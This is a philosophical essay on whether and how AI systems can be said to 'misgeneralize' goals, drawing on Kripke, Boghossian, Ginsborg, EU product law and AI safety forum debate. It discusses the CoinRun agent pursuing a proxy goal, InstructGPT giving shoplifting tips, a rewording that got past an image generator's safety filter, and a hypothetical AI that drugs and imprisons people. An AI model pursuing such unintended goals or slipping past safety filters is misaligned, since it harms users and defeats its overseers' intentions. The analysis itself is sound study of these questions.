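Williams wants an account of functions that allows for malfunction. In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as the role it plays in what a larger system can do. On this definition, a part that stops playing its role merely has a different role, and nothing has gone wrong. Williams holds that deployment functions avoid this problem, because a system is supposed to do what people deploy it to do. A component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is therefore malfunctioning. If its contribution is to carry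 information about something and it fails to do so, it misrepresents that thing.

Selected functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, but Williams prefers deployment functions because they fit the aims of interpretability researchers, who want to predict and repair failures and build more useful models. These researchers usually count something as a failure because it interferes with a task people now want done, even if training stabilized a different role.

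Suppose a science museum takes a model trained only to predict the next word and uses it to answer visitors' questions. A visitor asks whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The true answer is no, but suppose writers more often say yes, so the model answers "yes". That is the best prediction, but it is wrong by the museum's standard, because the museum deployed the model to tell visitors what is true.

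The two standards also give different verdicts on the model's components. A component might become more active the more often writers repeat a claim, and make the model more likely to answer "yes". It was useful in training because it tracked popularity, and it tracks the popularity of the claim about the Great Wall accurately. In the museum, however, it usually helps by indicating what is true, because most popular claims are true. On Williams's account, it presumably has the function of indicating truth and so misrepresents the facts about the Wall, even though it is doing the same thing it did in training.

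The component does not help with the question about the Wall, so its function has to come from the other questions it "usually" helps with, and it is unclear which questions count. If visitors mainly asked about myths, the component would seldom help, and it might have no function to fail at. The answer about the Wall would still be wrong, because the museum's purpose would be the same. Deployment therefore gives a much firmer standard for whole systems than for their parts, and a standard for whole systems is enough for claims of goal misgeneralization.

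Williams seems right about what interpretability researchers want, but training history is still useful to them. Although a system's use determines which of its outputs are failures, its training often explains why they happen. Researchers can better predict which questions the museum's model will get wrong if they know that its training favoured popular answers, and they can predict where the CoinRun agent will run if they know where the coin lay in training.

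### Excel art and the Love Bug

The museum has only one purpose for its model, but most software has many users with different purposes. Buda and colleagues use a "user-level theory" to account for them all. They count as users designers, programmers, owners, policy makers, end users, and even compilers and operating systems. On the older view, which they want to supplement, a program is correct if it does what its specification requires. On the user-level theory, the specification combines what all the users require, and a program is correct in the "pragmatic" sense when the users' requirements and ways of using it converge.

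The theory builds on Houkes and Vermaas's *Produced to Use* (2009), which characterizes artefacts as things embedded in "use plans". The use plan for a kettle, for instance, is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Users mostly learn such plans from other people. Designers tell users how they ought to use a thing, which according to *Knowledge of artefact functions* is why we can speak of "improper" use. Scheele's *Social Norms in Artefact Use* (2006) argues that a thing's proper function gives people an "institutional" reason to use it in a certain way.

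But users also make plans of their own. Some people cook food in their dishwashers, and *From dishwashing to dishwasher cooking* (Cardinale and Runde, 2021) calls this a user innovation in function. Buda and colleagues give two examples from the year 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi, newly retired, wanted to paint without paying for brushes or graphics programs, and found he could draw shapes with the line tool in Excel, a spreadsheet program, and fill them with colour. In Manila, Onel de Guzman could not afford an internet connection, so he wrote a program to steal other people's passwords. It arrived as an attachment to an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU", overwrote files, and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. The "Love Bug" reached about 10% of the computers connected to the internet.

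No specification provided for either use, so the older view classes both as misuse. Buda and colleagues think this view misses an obvious difference between the two, which they explain by what happened next. An odd use begins with one person and may spread to others. Experts then improve it. Digital artists did this with Excel, and malicious programmers produced more than 25 variants of the virus. Finally, the original designers notice and either adopt the use or try to prevent it. Microsoft added better drawing tools to Excel but blocked macros (small programs inside documents) that came from the internet.

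Buda and colleagues therefore say that an artefact displays a pragmatic miscomputation when it lets somebody carry out an unforeseen use that is "explicitly disallowed by the specification". Being unforeseen is not enough, so the definition rightly excludes Horiuchi's use, but it has an awkward consequence for the virus. They write that at first nobody had explicitly excluded such a use. Taken literally, the definition implies that there was no miscomputation during the original outbreak, and that a computer would display one only by running the virus after the ban.

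Goal misgeneralization raises the same difficulty because it tends to surprise people, and they seldom forbid what they have not thought of. Nobody had written a rule against running past the coin, for example. However, Buda and colleagues offer two further definitions for systems that learn from data, neither of which requires an explicit ban. An "implementation miscomputation" occurs when part of the system badly implements the designer's intentions. An "instruction miscomputation" occurs when the output conflicts with what the end user asked for or with what the user knows.

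They illustrate these definitions with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which they tested repeatedly between August 2024 and May 2025. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, they got realistic pictures of varied people. When they asked for a person holding a knife, they got cartoons of male characters, one of them a tomato, all holding wooden spoons. They attribute this to automatic measures against violent or biased pictures. Adding the words "in the kitchen" produced realistic pictures with knives. They classify the cartoons as miscomputations of both kinds. Leaving out the knife clearly went against the user's instruction, but if the company preferred a harmless spoon to a possible threat, the designers wanted the spoon.

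### Conflicting, changing and malicious uses

InstructGPT's shoplifting tips are a harder case of the same conflict. If OpenAI wanted the model to refuse such requests, then giving the tips failed to implement the designer's intention, but refusing would have gone against the user's instruction. Since either response is a miscomputation of some kind, neither can be correct in the pragmatic sense, which requires everyone's demands to converge. Buda and colleagues recognize that conflicts multiply once every user has some authority, and they leave how to divide responsibility for later work. Williams's definition has a similar gap, since it mentions people who "design, deploy, or use" a system without ranking them.

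Malicious users make it necessary to rank a system's uses. If a fraudster uses the museum's chatbot to write scam emails, then writing scams is one of its deployment functions, and the chatbot fails to perform that function when it refuses. Williams could accept this, since a lock that stays shut also fails to do what a burglar wants. But nobody would say that the chatbot *misgeneralized* by refusing. We could exclude malicious purposes, but identifying them requires a moral or legal standard, which the system's use does not supply.

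A change of use is less troubling. If a novelist takes over the museum's chatbot to write dialogue for a character who believes every popular myth, "yes" becomes the right answer about the Great Wall, although the model has not changed. The answer the museum's visitor received was still wrong, because the museum was using the model to inform people.

It is harder to say when a use has changed. A few schoolchildren asking the chatbot for homework help may not make it a homework tool, but thousands doing so every evening probably would, even if the museum never chose that use. Letting standards follow use too closely is also risky, because users adapt to what a system does badly. People who learned that the CoinRun agent ignored coins might use it only for reaching the ends of levels. The agent would then have no fault by the standard of use, although nobody had repaired it.

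### How European law picks a standard

Lawmakers have to resolve these conflicts, since somebody has to pay when a product injures a person. The European Union's AI Act defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, the promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. A designer's unrecorded wishes are therefore not part of the system's intended purpose.

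The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Both definitions are in Article 3, which has applied since 2 February 2025. They matter most for systems the Act classes as high-risk, although the duties on those systems follow a later timetable. Providers of such systems must assess the risks of both the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. If another company gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, that company legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

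The Product Liability Directive of 2024 sets a different standard, which now applies to software. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to go on learning after its release. According to the preamble, the test is based on the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not on the product's fitness for use. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

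Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chatbot how many painkillers she can safely take, and she is injured after following its answer. According to its instructions, the chatbot is for questions about science. Under the AI Act's definitions, she used it outside its intended purpose, but in a way the provider could probably have foreseen. Under the Directive, a court might find the product defective even though nobody built it to give medical advice. The false answer about the Great Wall would not make the chatbot defective, because that answer endangers no one. So the legal standards only partly overlap with the standard of use.

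These laws specify whose expectations count, which neither Williams nor Buda and colleagues do. But nobody could list in advance everything that is "reasonably foreseeable" or that the public is "entitled to expect", so judges have to decide case by case, and other judges can overrule them.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

On the "sceptical solution" that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, all rule-following depends on people checking and correcting one another. Kripke calls the solution sceptical because it is built on the sceptic's main point, that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition. It explains when people may say that she means addition, rather than what would make it true.

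Roughly, people may say that Jones means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums. She can make mistakes, as long as she seems to be following the same procedure as everyone else. If she answers 5 to 68 + 57, people will not treat it as a careless mistake, and if she often gives such answers, they will stop saying that she means addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point of such judgements with the example of a customer buying five apples, who wants to know which grocers count as she does and which might do something "quus-like".

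The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this account, there can be no private language. If we consider Jones in isolation, there is nobody for her to agree or disagree with, so saying that she follows a rule has no content. Kripke did not think this ruled out Robinson Crusoe adding on his island. He suggested that when we say Crusoe adds, we apply our own tests to him and in that sense take him into our community.

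People can also apply their tests to a network. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Wittgenstein to argue that in exchanges between people and language models, only the people judge, enforce standards of correctness, and answer for the results. Fenoglio takes the rule-following argument to show that "no fact about an isolated system determines normative status", however capable the system is, but leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a place in the practice.

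Fenoglio puts the enforcement of correctness on the receiver's side, which fits the CoinRun agent well, since nobody expects it to accept criticism. But a single receiver is not enough. The museum's visitor may believe the model's answer that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and go home satisfied. The answer is wrong because other people can check it and would correct both her and the model. Kripke's appeal to a whole community is better on this point.

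### Testing and correcting a model

Much of what companies do before and after they release a model resembles the practice Kripke describes. Evaluators ask the model questions, compare its answers with their own, and decide whether it agrees with them often enough. After release, users report bad answers, and the company retrains the model or changes its instructions. Some of these reports become new test questions. As Barman and colleagues remark, a benchmark is a frozen record of such judgements. Correction continues after the benchmark is made.

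Kripke's account also suggests that "misgeneralized" is an odd word for a system that has mastered a rule. The CoinRun agent regularly ran past coins in plain view, which is closer to answering 5 to 68 + 57 than to forgetting to carry, as an adult who can add sometimes does. By Kripke's criteria, people should therefore stop saying that the agent follows the rule "seek the coin". They can still call its behaviour wrong, just as a teacher marks a child's sums wrong before the child has learned to add. The teacher judges the sums by the rule being taught, and has the authority to correct them regardless of what the child has grasped so far.

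The analogy is weaker for trust. Few customers test a grocer before they buy apples, and those who did would stop after a few sums, because people who agree about small numbers nearly always agree about larger ones. Kripke treats this as a basic fact about human beings, without which the practice would be pointless. Agreement on familiar cases is a less reliable guide to what a network will do in new ones. The CoinRun agent did what a coin-seeker would do on level after level, then did something else when the coin moved. "Often enough" therefore has to be a stricter standard for a network than for a grocer, and evaluators have to look for cases where the likely rival rules require different behavior.

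### A community that is mistaken or undecided

One worry is that everyone might be wrong. If the museum's staff, its visitors and the model's testers all believe the myth about the Great Wall, they will all approve the answer "yes", even though it is false.

Kripke replies that the solution does not define the right answer as the one the community gives. He warns that such a definition would be another dispositional theory, with the community in place of Jones, and open to some of the same objections. The community's dispositions are also finite, and they include dispositions to make mistakes, since everyone might call Boghossian's horsey-looking cow a horse on a dark enough night.

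Under this solution, people may call an answer wrong when it conflicts with the one they confidently give, and their agreement makes this practice useful. The solution does not include the further claim that 125 is correct *because* people agree on it. But Kripke also accepts that nobody is in a position to correct a whole community that settles on an answer and sticks to it.

This is less alarming for factual questions than it sounds, because the practice of people who care about the Great Wall includes calculating how wide it would look from the Moon. One person who does the calculation can overrule everyone else. The practice of judging whether an answer is harmless has no comparable procedure. If everyone who evaluates a model overlooks the same kind of harm, the model will pass, and they may never discover their mistake.

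Philosophers have also charged the sceptical solution with incoherence. On the usual reading, Kripke's Wittgenstein holds that "Jones means addition" does not state a fact but has some other function. The Stanford entry replies that sentences with other functions need rules too. "Let's write a fugue!" states no fact, but there are right and wrong occasions for saying it. The rule might be that Glenn may say it only when he plans to write a fugue. Or that rule might hold only until some future date, after which he may say it only when he plans to write a novel. Something has to rule out the second possibility, but the sceptic has denied that any fact about meaning could. The same problem arises for the rule that people may say Jones means addition when she agrees with them "often enough".

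The objection is serious for a theory of all meaning, but it largely disappears if we apply the solution only to machines. We can assume that people's words have definite meanings, however they get them, and hold that claims about what a network should do rest on human practices of testing and correction. This view is coherent, but it takes human meaning for granted, as the defence of designer intent did.

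A practice may also have no answer to a new question, though it can settle more than anyone has written down. Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her small sons a list of rules before a dinner party. They were not to use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. She had not thought to forbid eating the daisies on the dining table, and the boys ate them. No rule on the list covered the daisies, but hardly any adult would have needed to ask whether to eat them.

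Seo and Thorson hold that whether an AI follows a rule always depends on a community of speakers, and they point out that for ethical rules there may be no agreed community to consult. People disagree about abortion and capital punishment, and they disagreed about face masks during the pandemic. If a model answers a question that divides people, one group will count its answer as a mistake and another will not, so the result largely depends on which group evaluates the answer.

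The philosopher George Wilson takes a more radical view of Kripke's argument, on which what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". Critics object that this makes meaning subjective, or that the sceptic's challenge applies to it as well. But the view fits what happens when a system is in use. People see an output that nobody foresaw, argue about it, and reach a verdict that guides later cases. The difficulty is with the output that started the argument. If shared practice had not yet settled whether that output was correct, the system broke no rule in producing it, and a later verdict cannot change that.

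De Guzman benefited from this principle. Philippine prosecutors charged him over the Love Bug but had to drop the case because the country had no law against writing such a program when he released it. The legislature soon passed one, but it could not apply to what he had already done. The people who lost their files still knew, without a new law, that he had wronged them.

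## Whether correctness implies an ought

Saying that somebody did wrong implies that he ought to have acted differently. Calling something "incorrect" less clearly implies this. An answer in a pub quiz can be incorrect although nobody had a duty to get it right. If "misgeneralized" works the same way, a claim of goal misgeneralization may not have to meet Kripke's normativity condition, which intentions, rewards, training histories, data and uses all have trouble meeting.

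Since Kripke's book, philosophers of language have argued about whether "correct" implies "ought", because he assumed that what a speaker means affects what she ought to say.

### The simple argument

The best-known defence of this step comes from Boghossian's 1989 survey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls it "the simple argument". It has one premise and one conclusion:

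- If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- Therefore, if "green" means green for her, she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

The conclusion is too strong. It would require the speaker to call every green thing green, but there are far more green things than anyone could describe, and most people accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The philosopher Daniel Whiting first proposed only that the speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing *only if* it is green. De Souza Filho (2025), in *Semantic naturalism and the normativity of meaning*, agrees with the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi that this is too weak, because it implies that the speaker has no duty to call a red car green, but not that she has a duty to refrain. Whiting later replaced "ought" with "may". On this version,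 the speaker may call a thing green if and only if it is green, so she may not call the red car green, and she can always comply by saying nothing.

A prohibition of this kind would be enough for a claim of misgeneralization, because such a claim need not specify the right output. For example, the claim that InstructGPT misgeneralized when it gave shoplifting tips need not specify what it should have written instead.

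### Sorting without prescribing

Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept the premise but deny that any version of the conclusion follows from it. In their view, "correct" only sorts uses of "green" into two kinds, such as the true and the false. Someone who calls a red car green says something false, but whether she ought not to say it is a separate question. Boghossian concedes this point to his critics in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*. A person who means addition by "+" and wants to mislead her audience ought to give them a wrong answer.

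Whiting replies that stronger considerations can outweigh the duty to use words correctly, as they outweigh many duties. But Hattiangadi argues that the speaker has no obligation to call the car red if neither she nor her audience cares whether what she says is true. Mere lack of interest does not cancel even a weak duty. Whiting insists that the speaker still breaks a semantic rule, though not a serious one.

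Hattiangadi illustrates the two senses of "correct" with a theme park where it is correct for a child to play only if she is at least one metre tall. De Souza Filho explains this could mean that the park does not allow shorter children to play, or only that playing is not safe for them. On the second reading, the rule sorts children by height and forbids nothing without the further rule that children may play only where it is safe.

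Whiting objects that if the rule is in force, people can rightly criticize a short child who plays anyway. De Souza Filho, following Miller, asks what "in force" means. If it means that the park's managers accept the rule, then a rule that admits only children who ate cornflakes on some Tuesday in the past year could also be in force, even though nobody would have a good reason to obey it. If it means that people *ought* to accept the rule, Whiting has assumed what he wanted to prove.

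This is a good answer to the claim that "correct" always implies an "ought", although it may still sometimes imply one. So a claim of misgeneralization classifies some outputs as incorrect, but that alone does not establish that anyone ought to have done anything.

A distinction due to Gideon Rosen gives Whiting a better argument. A pianist who plays the right notes of the *Moonlight Sonata* gives a performance with a certain feature, which anyone can check against the score. Calling the performance correct adds that this feature is what makes performances of the sonata correct. Similarly, even if it is a plain fact that "green" is true of a leaf, calling that use of the word correct might add something normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that it might, but replies that the distinction does not show that it does. Both sides agree on which uses of "green" are correct,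 so Whiting still has to explain why a theory of meaning needs the normative addition.

The distinction is useful for networks whichever side of this dispute is right. "The agent ran past the coin" describes the agent's behaviour without relying on a standard. "The agent got it wrong" needs a standard, because it adds that running past coins makes behaviour wrong for this agent.

### Rules that come before meaning and rules that follow from it

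The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes two ways norms might be essential to meaning. A *meaning-determining* norm helps give a word its meaning, while a *meaning-engendered* norm holds because the word already has one. Kripke was concerned with meaning-engendered norms, since he thought Jones ought to answer 125 because she means addition.

Games are the usual model for norms that come before correctness. Kicking a ball into a net counts as scoring only because football has a rule to that effect. In CoinRun, touching the coin counts as winning for the same sort of reason. But a rule about what counts as winning does not imply that anyone ought to win. For example, a father who deliberately loses to his daughter at chess breaks none of its rules.

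Some of the rules that make up a game tell players what to do. Ice hockey forbids spearing an opponent with the stick. The rule applies even to a player who does it on purpose, because he accepted the rules by joining the game, whereas the CoinRun agent has not accepted any rules.

Deriving an "ought" from the agent's own rule, as Kripke derives one from what Jones means, would not help either. It would imply that the agent ought to have run to the right, so a rule about coins has to come from somebody else.

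### Three readings of the CoinRun claim

Suppose a researcher watches the agent run past a coin and reports that it misgeneralized. She might mean only that its moves differ from those given by *f*\*, the target mapping in Shah and colleagues' definition, which here directs the agent to the coin wherever it is. This classification is easy to check and doesn't imply that the network or its builders ought to do anything. But the agent's moves also differ from those given by countless other mappings, such as one that keeps it waiting at the left-hand wall, and the researcher would not call those differences misgeneralization.

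She can fix this by saying that *f*\* is the mapping the designers wanted. Her claim is still purely descriptive, and even a burglar could accept it. If he walks past an alarm that its makers trained to detect intruders, and it stays silent, he can agree that it misgeneralized and be glad, without thinking that the alarm or anybody else ought to have done better. This is fairly strong evidence that "misgeneralized", as people use it, does not need an "ought" that applies to everyone.

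However, dropping the "ought" removes only one of Kripke's demands. The designers' wishes must still favour "seek the coin" over its rivals in levels nobody considered, and the agent must still be able to depart from those wishes. Kripke's sceptic can also ask why one way of deriving a mapping from the designers' wishes is better than another that gives a quus-like result.

On another reading, the researcher is advising that anyone who wants coins ought not to deploy this agent. Philosophers call this kind of "ought" instrumental. In Georg Henrik von Wright's example, if you want to make a hut habitable, you ought to heat it. The researcher's advice binds the builders and users only as long as they want coins, and it does not bind the network.

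The advice is often sensible, but it does not follow from the misgeneralization alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, the agent collected the coin slightly more often than the random script did, so somebody who wanted coins and had only those two options should have deployed the agent. A fact can also support an instrumental "ought" without being normative itself, as rain does when it gives people who want to stay dry a reason to carry an umbrella.

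The strongest reading is that the network itself did what it should not have done. This reading is the closest to what Kripke says about Jones, but it is hard to defend, because it makes little sense to require an agent to do what it cannot. Shah and colleagues do require the network to be capable, but they test this by whether it can be quickly tuned, which mainly concerns what its builders could have done.

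It is also unclear how a rule about coins could be in force for the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule might be in force for a speaker because she is trying to follow it, because she accepts it, or regardless of her attitude, as laws apply to citizens who reject them. The CoinRun agent presumably neither accepts a rule about coins nor tries to follow one. Such a rule might still apply to the agent as laws apply to citizens, but citizens can usually find out what the law requires, whereas the agent could not have found out that it was supposed to want the coin.

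Still, it sounds natural to say that the agent should have gone for the coin, perhaps because "should" does not always prescribe an action. The entry distinguishes norms for action from norms of being, which concern how things ought to be. A station clock ought to show the right time, but nobody thinks the clock has a duty. If it is slow, whoever maintains it has the duty to correct it. If "the agent should have gone for the coin" is a claim of this kind, any duty it implies falls on the people who built or deployed the agent.

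### "Misgeneralization" or "malgeneralization"

Some AI safety researchers have objected to the word "misgeneralization", for different reasons. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nate Soares (2023) imagined two AI systems that both seem to be trying to make people happy during training. The first has learned a slightly wrong concept of happiness, and when it becomes powerful it locks everyone in separate cells and drugs them with opiates. The second has only other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happen to balance in a way that pleases people during training but not afterwards.

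Soares finds "misgeneralization" misleading in both cases, and more so in the second, because that system had no concept of happiness to extend. He compares it to primates who invent condoms. They were never pursuing genetic fitness, so they are not extending a concept of it badly. He worries that people who confuse the two cases will expect the problem to go away as AI systems get better at understanding human concepts, when the difficulty is to make a system care about the right one. His objection concerns what went on inside the system, and he could make it even if everyone agreed on what the system should have done.

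In the discussion below the post, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explained that he uses "generalization" neutrally, for whatever a system does in situations beyond those it trained on. For him, the prefix "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, not the system's. A commenter identified only as Joe agreed but thought "misgeneralization" still suggested "too strong an idea of some natural correct generalization". He preferred "malgeneralization", for an outcome that he disliked but that was not incorrect.

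Byrnes replied that a programmer who expects X from her software and gets Y will tell a friend that it "did the wrong thing", meaning wrong by the specification or the idea in her head. Byrnes argued that "misgeneralization" can work the same way. Joe granted that the usage was not entirely wrong but still found it unhelpful, and admitted that people might take the "mal" in the new word to be short for "malicious". Neither Byrnes nor Joe was very attached to the new word.

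Byrnes at first described the system as generalizing in a way that makes the programmer unhappy. After Joe's reply, he changed this to behaviour that is wrong with respect to what she intended the software to do. The correction is important because whether behaviour is intended and whether people like it are separate questions. Suppose a company wants an agent that collects coins, gets one that runs to the end of each level, and finds that its customers prefer it. The agent has misgeneralized, even though nobody is unhappy with the result. An agent can also do exactly what its designers intended and have results that everyone dislikes. The abstract of Shah and colleagues' paper does not separate what is unintended from what is undesired, since it uses both "unintended" and "undesired" to describe goals.

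Joe is right that the CoinRun training levels have no natural correct continuation. But the programmer can say "wrong" without assuming there is one, and so can a speaker who says "misgeneralized", if she can say whose plan she has in mind. "Malgeneralization" would avoid the false suggestion that such a continuation exists, but it would no longer distinguish between a departure from the plan and a bad plan.

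That distinction came up in the same thread, where one of the researchers behind Langosco and colleagues' paper classed Soares's first system as misspecification, because a system rewarded for making people happy is doing fine on its training objective if it makes them happy with drugs. This assumes that the people in the cells count as happy, and another commenter said that whether they did seemed to matter. The researcher also conceded that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution.

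### Adopting a standard

Criticism can go beyond classifying what someone did and still not tell anyone what to do. Boghossian now thinks correctness is a matter of this kind of criticism. People adopt a standard for playing a piece of music, dancing a dance or folding a bicycle. Reason may not require them to adopt it, but once they have, later performances are correct or incorrect by that standard. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* gives a similar account of rules. Adopting a rule does not oblige anyone to follow it in future, but it allows a departure to be intelligibly called a mistake and not merely a difference.

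Boghossian uses false belief as an example of criticism without prescription. Someone with misleading evidence may have believed exactly what she ought to have believed, yet something is wrong with her belief. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's training levels were misleading about the coin. Running right was as good a policy as any they supported, but it was still the wrong one for an agent that was supposed to collect coins.

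But the designers, not the agent, adopted the standard about coins. On Boghossian's account, a person follows a rule only if she has accepted it and her acceptance explains and justifies what she does. The designers' acceptance explains why they gave points for the coin, but it does not explain the agent's moves in the way that Jones's grasp of addition explains her answers. The agent was therefore not following their rule, even in training.

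Behaviour can be judged incorrect even if whatever produced it has not adopted a rule, as when a player piano with a misprinted roll plays the *Moonlight Sonata* incorrectly. So Boghossian's view supports saying that an agent that misgeneralizes its goal behaved incorrectly, but not that it broke a rule of its own.

Language models are a harder case. A model trained on its developer's written principles can quote them and offer them as reasons for refusing a request, which looks much more like accepting a rule. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples in which an assistant explained its reasons changed a model's behaviour more than examples of good behaviour alone. This is evidence that the reasons affect what a model learns, but weaker evidence that the model has accepted them, because it might learn to produce both the reasons and the behaviour without the reasons explaining the behaviour.

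### Taking a response to be appropriate

Ginsborg requires less than the acceptance of a rule. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, she compares a child learning to sort green things with a parrot learning to say "green". Both go beyond their examples because of a natural tendency. Even if everything in the parrot's training was green, opaque and inedible, a typical parrot will still say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. The training alone does not explain this, since it fits a narrower rule equally well.

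The child has the same kind of tendency, but she also takes each response to be appropriate given what went before, even though she does not yet have the concept of green. Ginsborg calls this "primitive normativity". In her later paper, she finds it in some of Wittgenstein's simplest examples, such as learning to clap whenever somebody else claps, where there are no words to interpret and no claims that could be true or false.

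The CoinRun agent seems more like the parrot. The biases built into its network and training method play the same role as the parrot's natural tendency, and they help explain why the agent went right even though its training was also consistent with going for the coin. Training gives the agent dispositions, but there is no obvious reason to think it also takes its moves to be appropriate.

On Ginsborg's account, if Jones forgets to carry and answers 115, she makes a mistake because she fails to give the answer she is disposed to regard as appropriate. The nearest thing to such an attitude in the CoinRun agent is probably the part of the network that estimates future reward, which gave its highest estimates near the wall. If these estimates count as the agent's view of what is appropriate, the agent acted on that view and made no mistake, and if they do not, it has no such view to violate.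 Ginsborg's account therefore does not support the claim that the network failed by its own standard.

A language model that gives an answer and then calls it wrong when asked is more like Jones. But Miller doubts that anyone can take a response to be appropriate without already assuming that some standard governs it. This doubt is especially serious for a model, because it could have learned from people's judgements when to call an answer "wrong".

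The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Sultanescu's dilemma for Ginsborg. Whether a use is correct must not depend on the speaker's own perspective, but she must have some perspective on it, or her behaviour would be arbitrary. Sultanescu argues that Ginsborg's account cannot meet both demands. A standard that designers apply to the CoinRun agent meets the first but not the second, which would be a serious defect in an account of what the agent *means* but not in a standard for judging a product.

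### What a classification leaves out

If "the agent misgeneralized" means only that the agent departed from what its designers wanted, the claim does not give anyone grounds for blame. The researchers who kept the coin at the right-hand end during training did nothing wrong, even though their agent later ran past it. A company that trained a hospital robot on equally narrow examples and sold it without further tests might have done something very wrong. The description of the failure could be the same in both cases. Whether the company is to blame depends on what it owed the patients, and being able to establish the failure before arguing about fault is probably an advantage.

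Losing the grounds for correction is more awkward. The difference between the agent's behaviour and *f*\* is symmetrical, so somebody could remove it by retraining the agent or by giving up on *f*\*. Calling the agent's behaviour a mistake, however, implies that the agent should change. The classification helps an engineer who has already decided to retrain the agent, because it identifies which moves need to change, but her decision needs a further reason, such as that she still wants coins.

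The philosopher Alan Millar argues that someone who joins the practice of using "green" to mean green is committed to using it that way, but that it does not follow that she ought to, because she may have good reasons to leave the practice. The builders of an agent can likewise have good reasons to abandon the goal they started with.

The classification is least helpful when standards conflict. InstructGPT's shoplifting tips depart from what a harmless assistant would write, but a refusal would have departed from what the user requested. Neither fact gives OpenAI a reason to prefer one response to the other. To choose, the company has to consider how the tips would benefit the user and harm the shopkeeper. These effects would matter just as much if nobody had described the tips as a misgeneralization.
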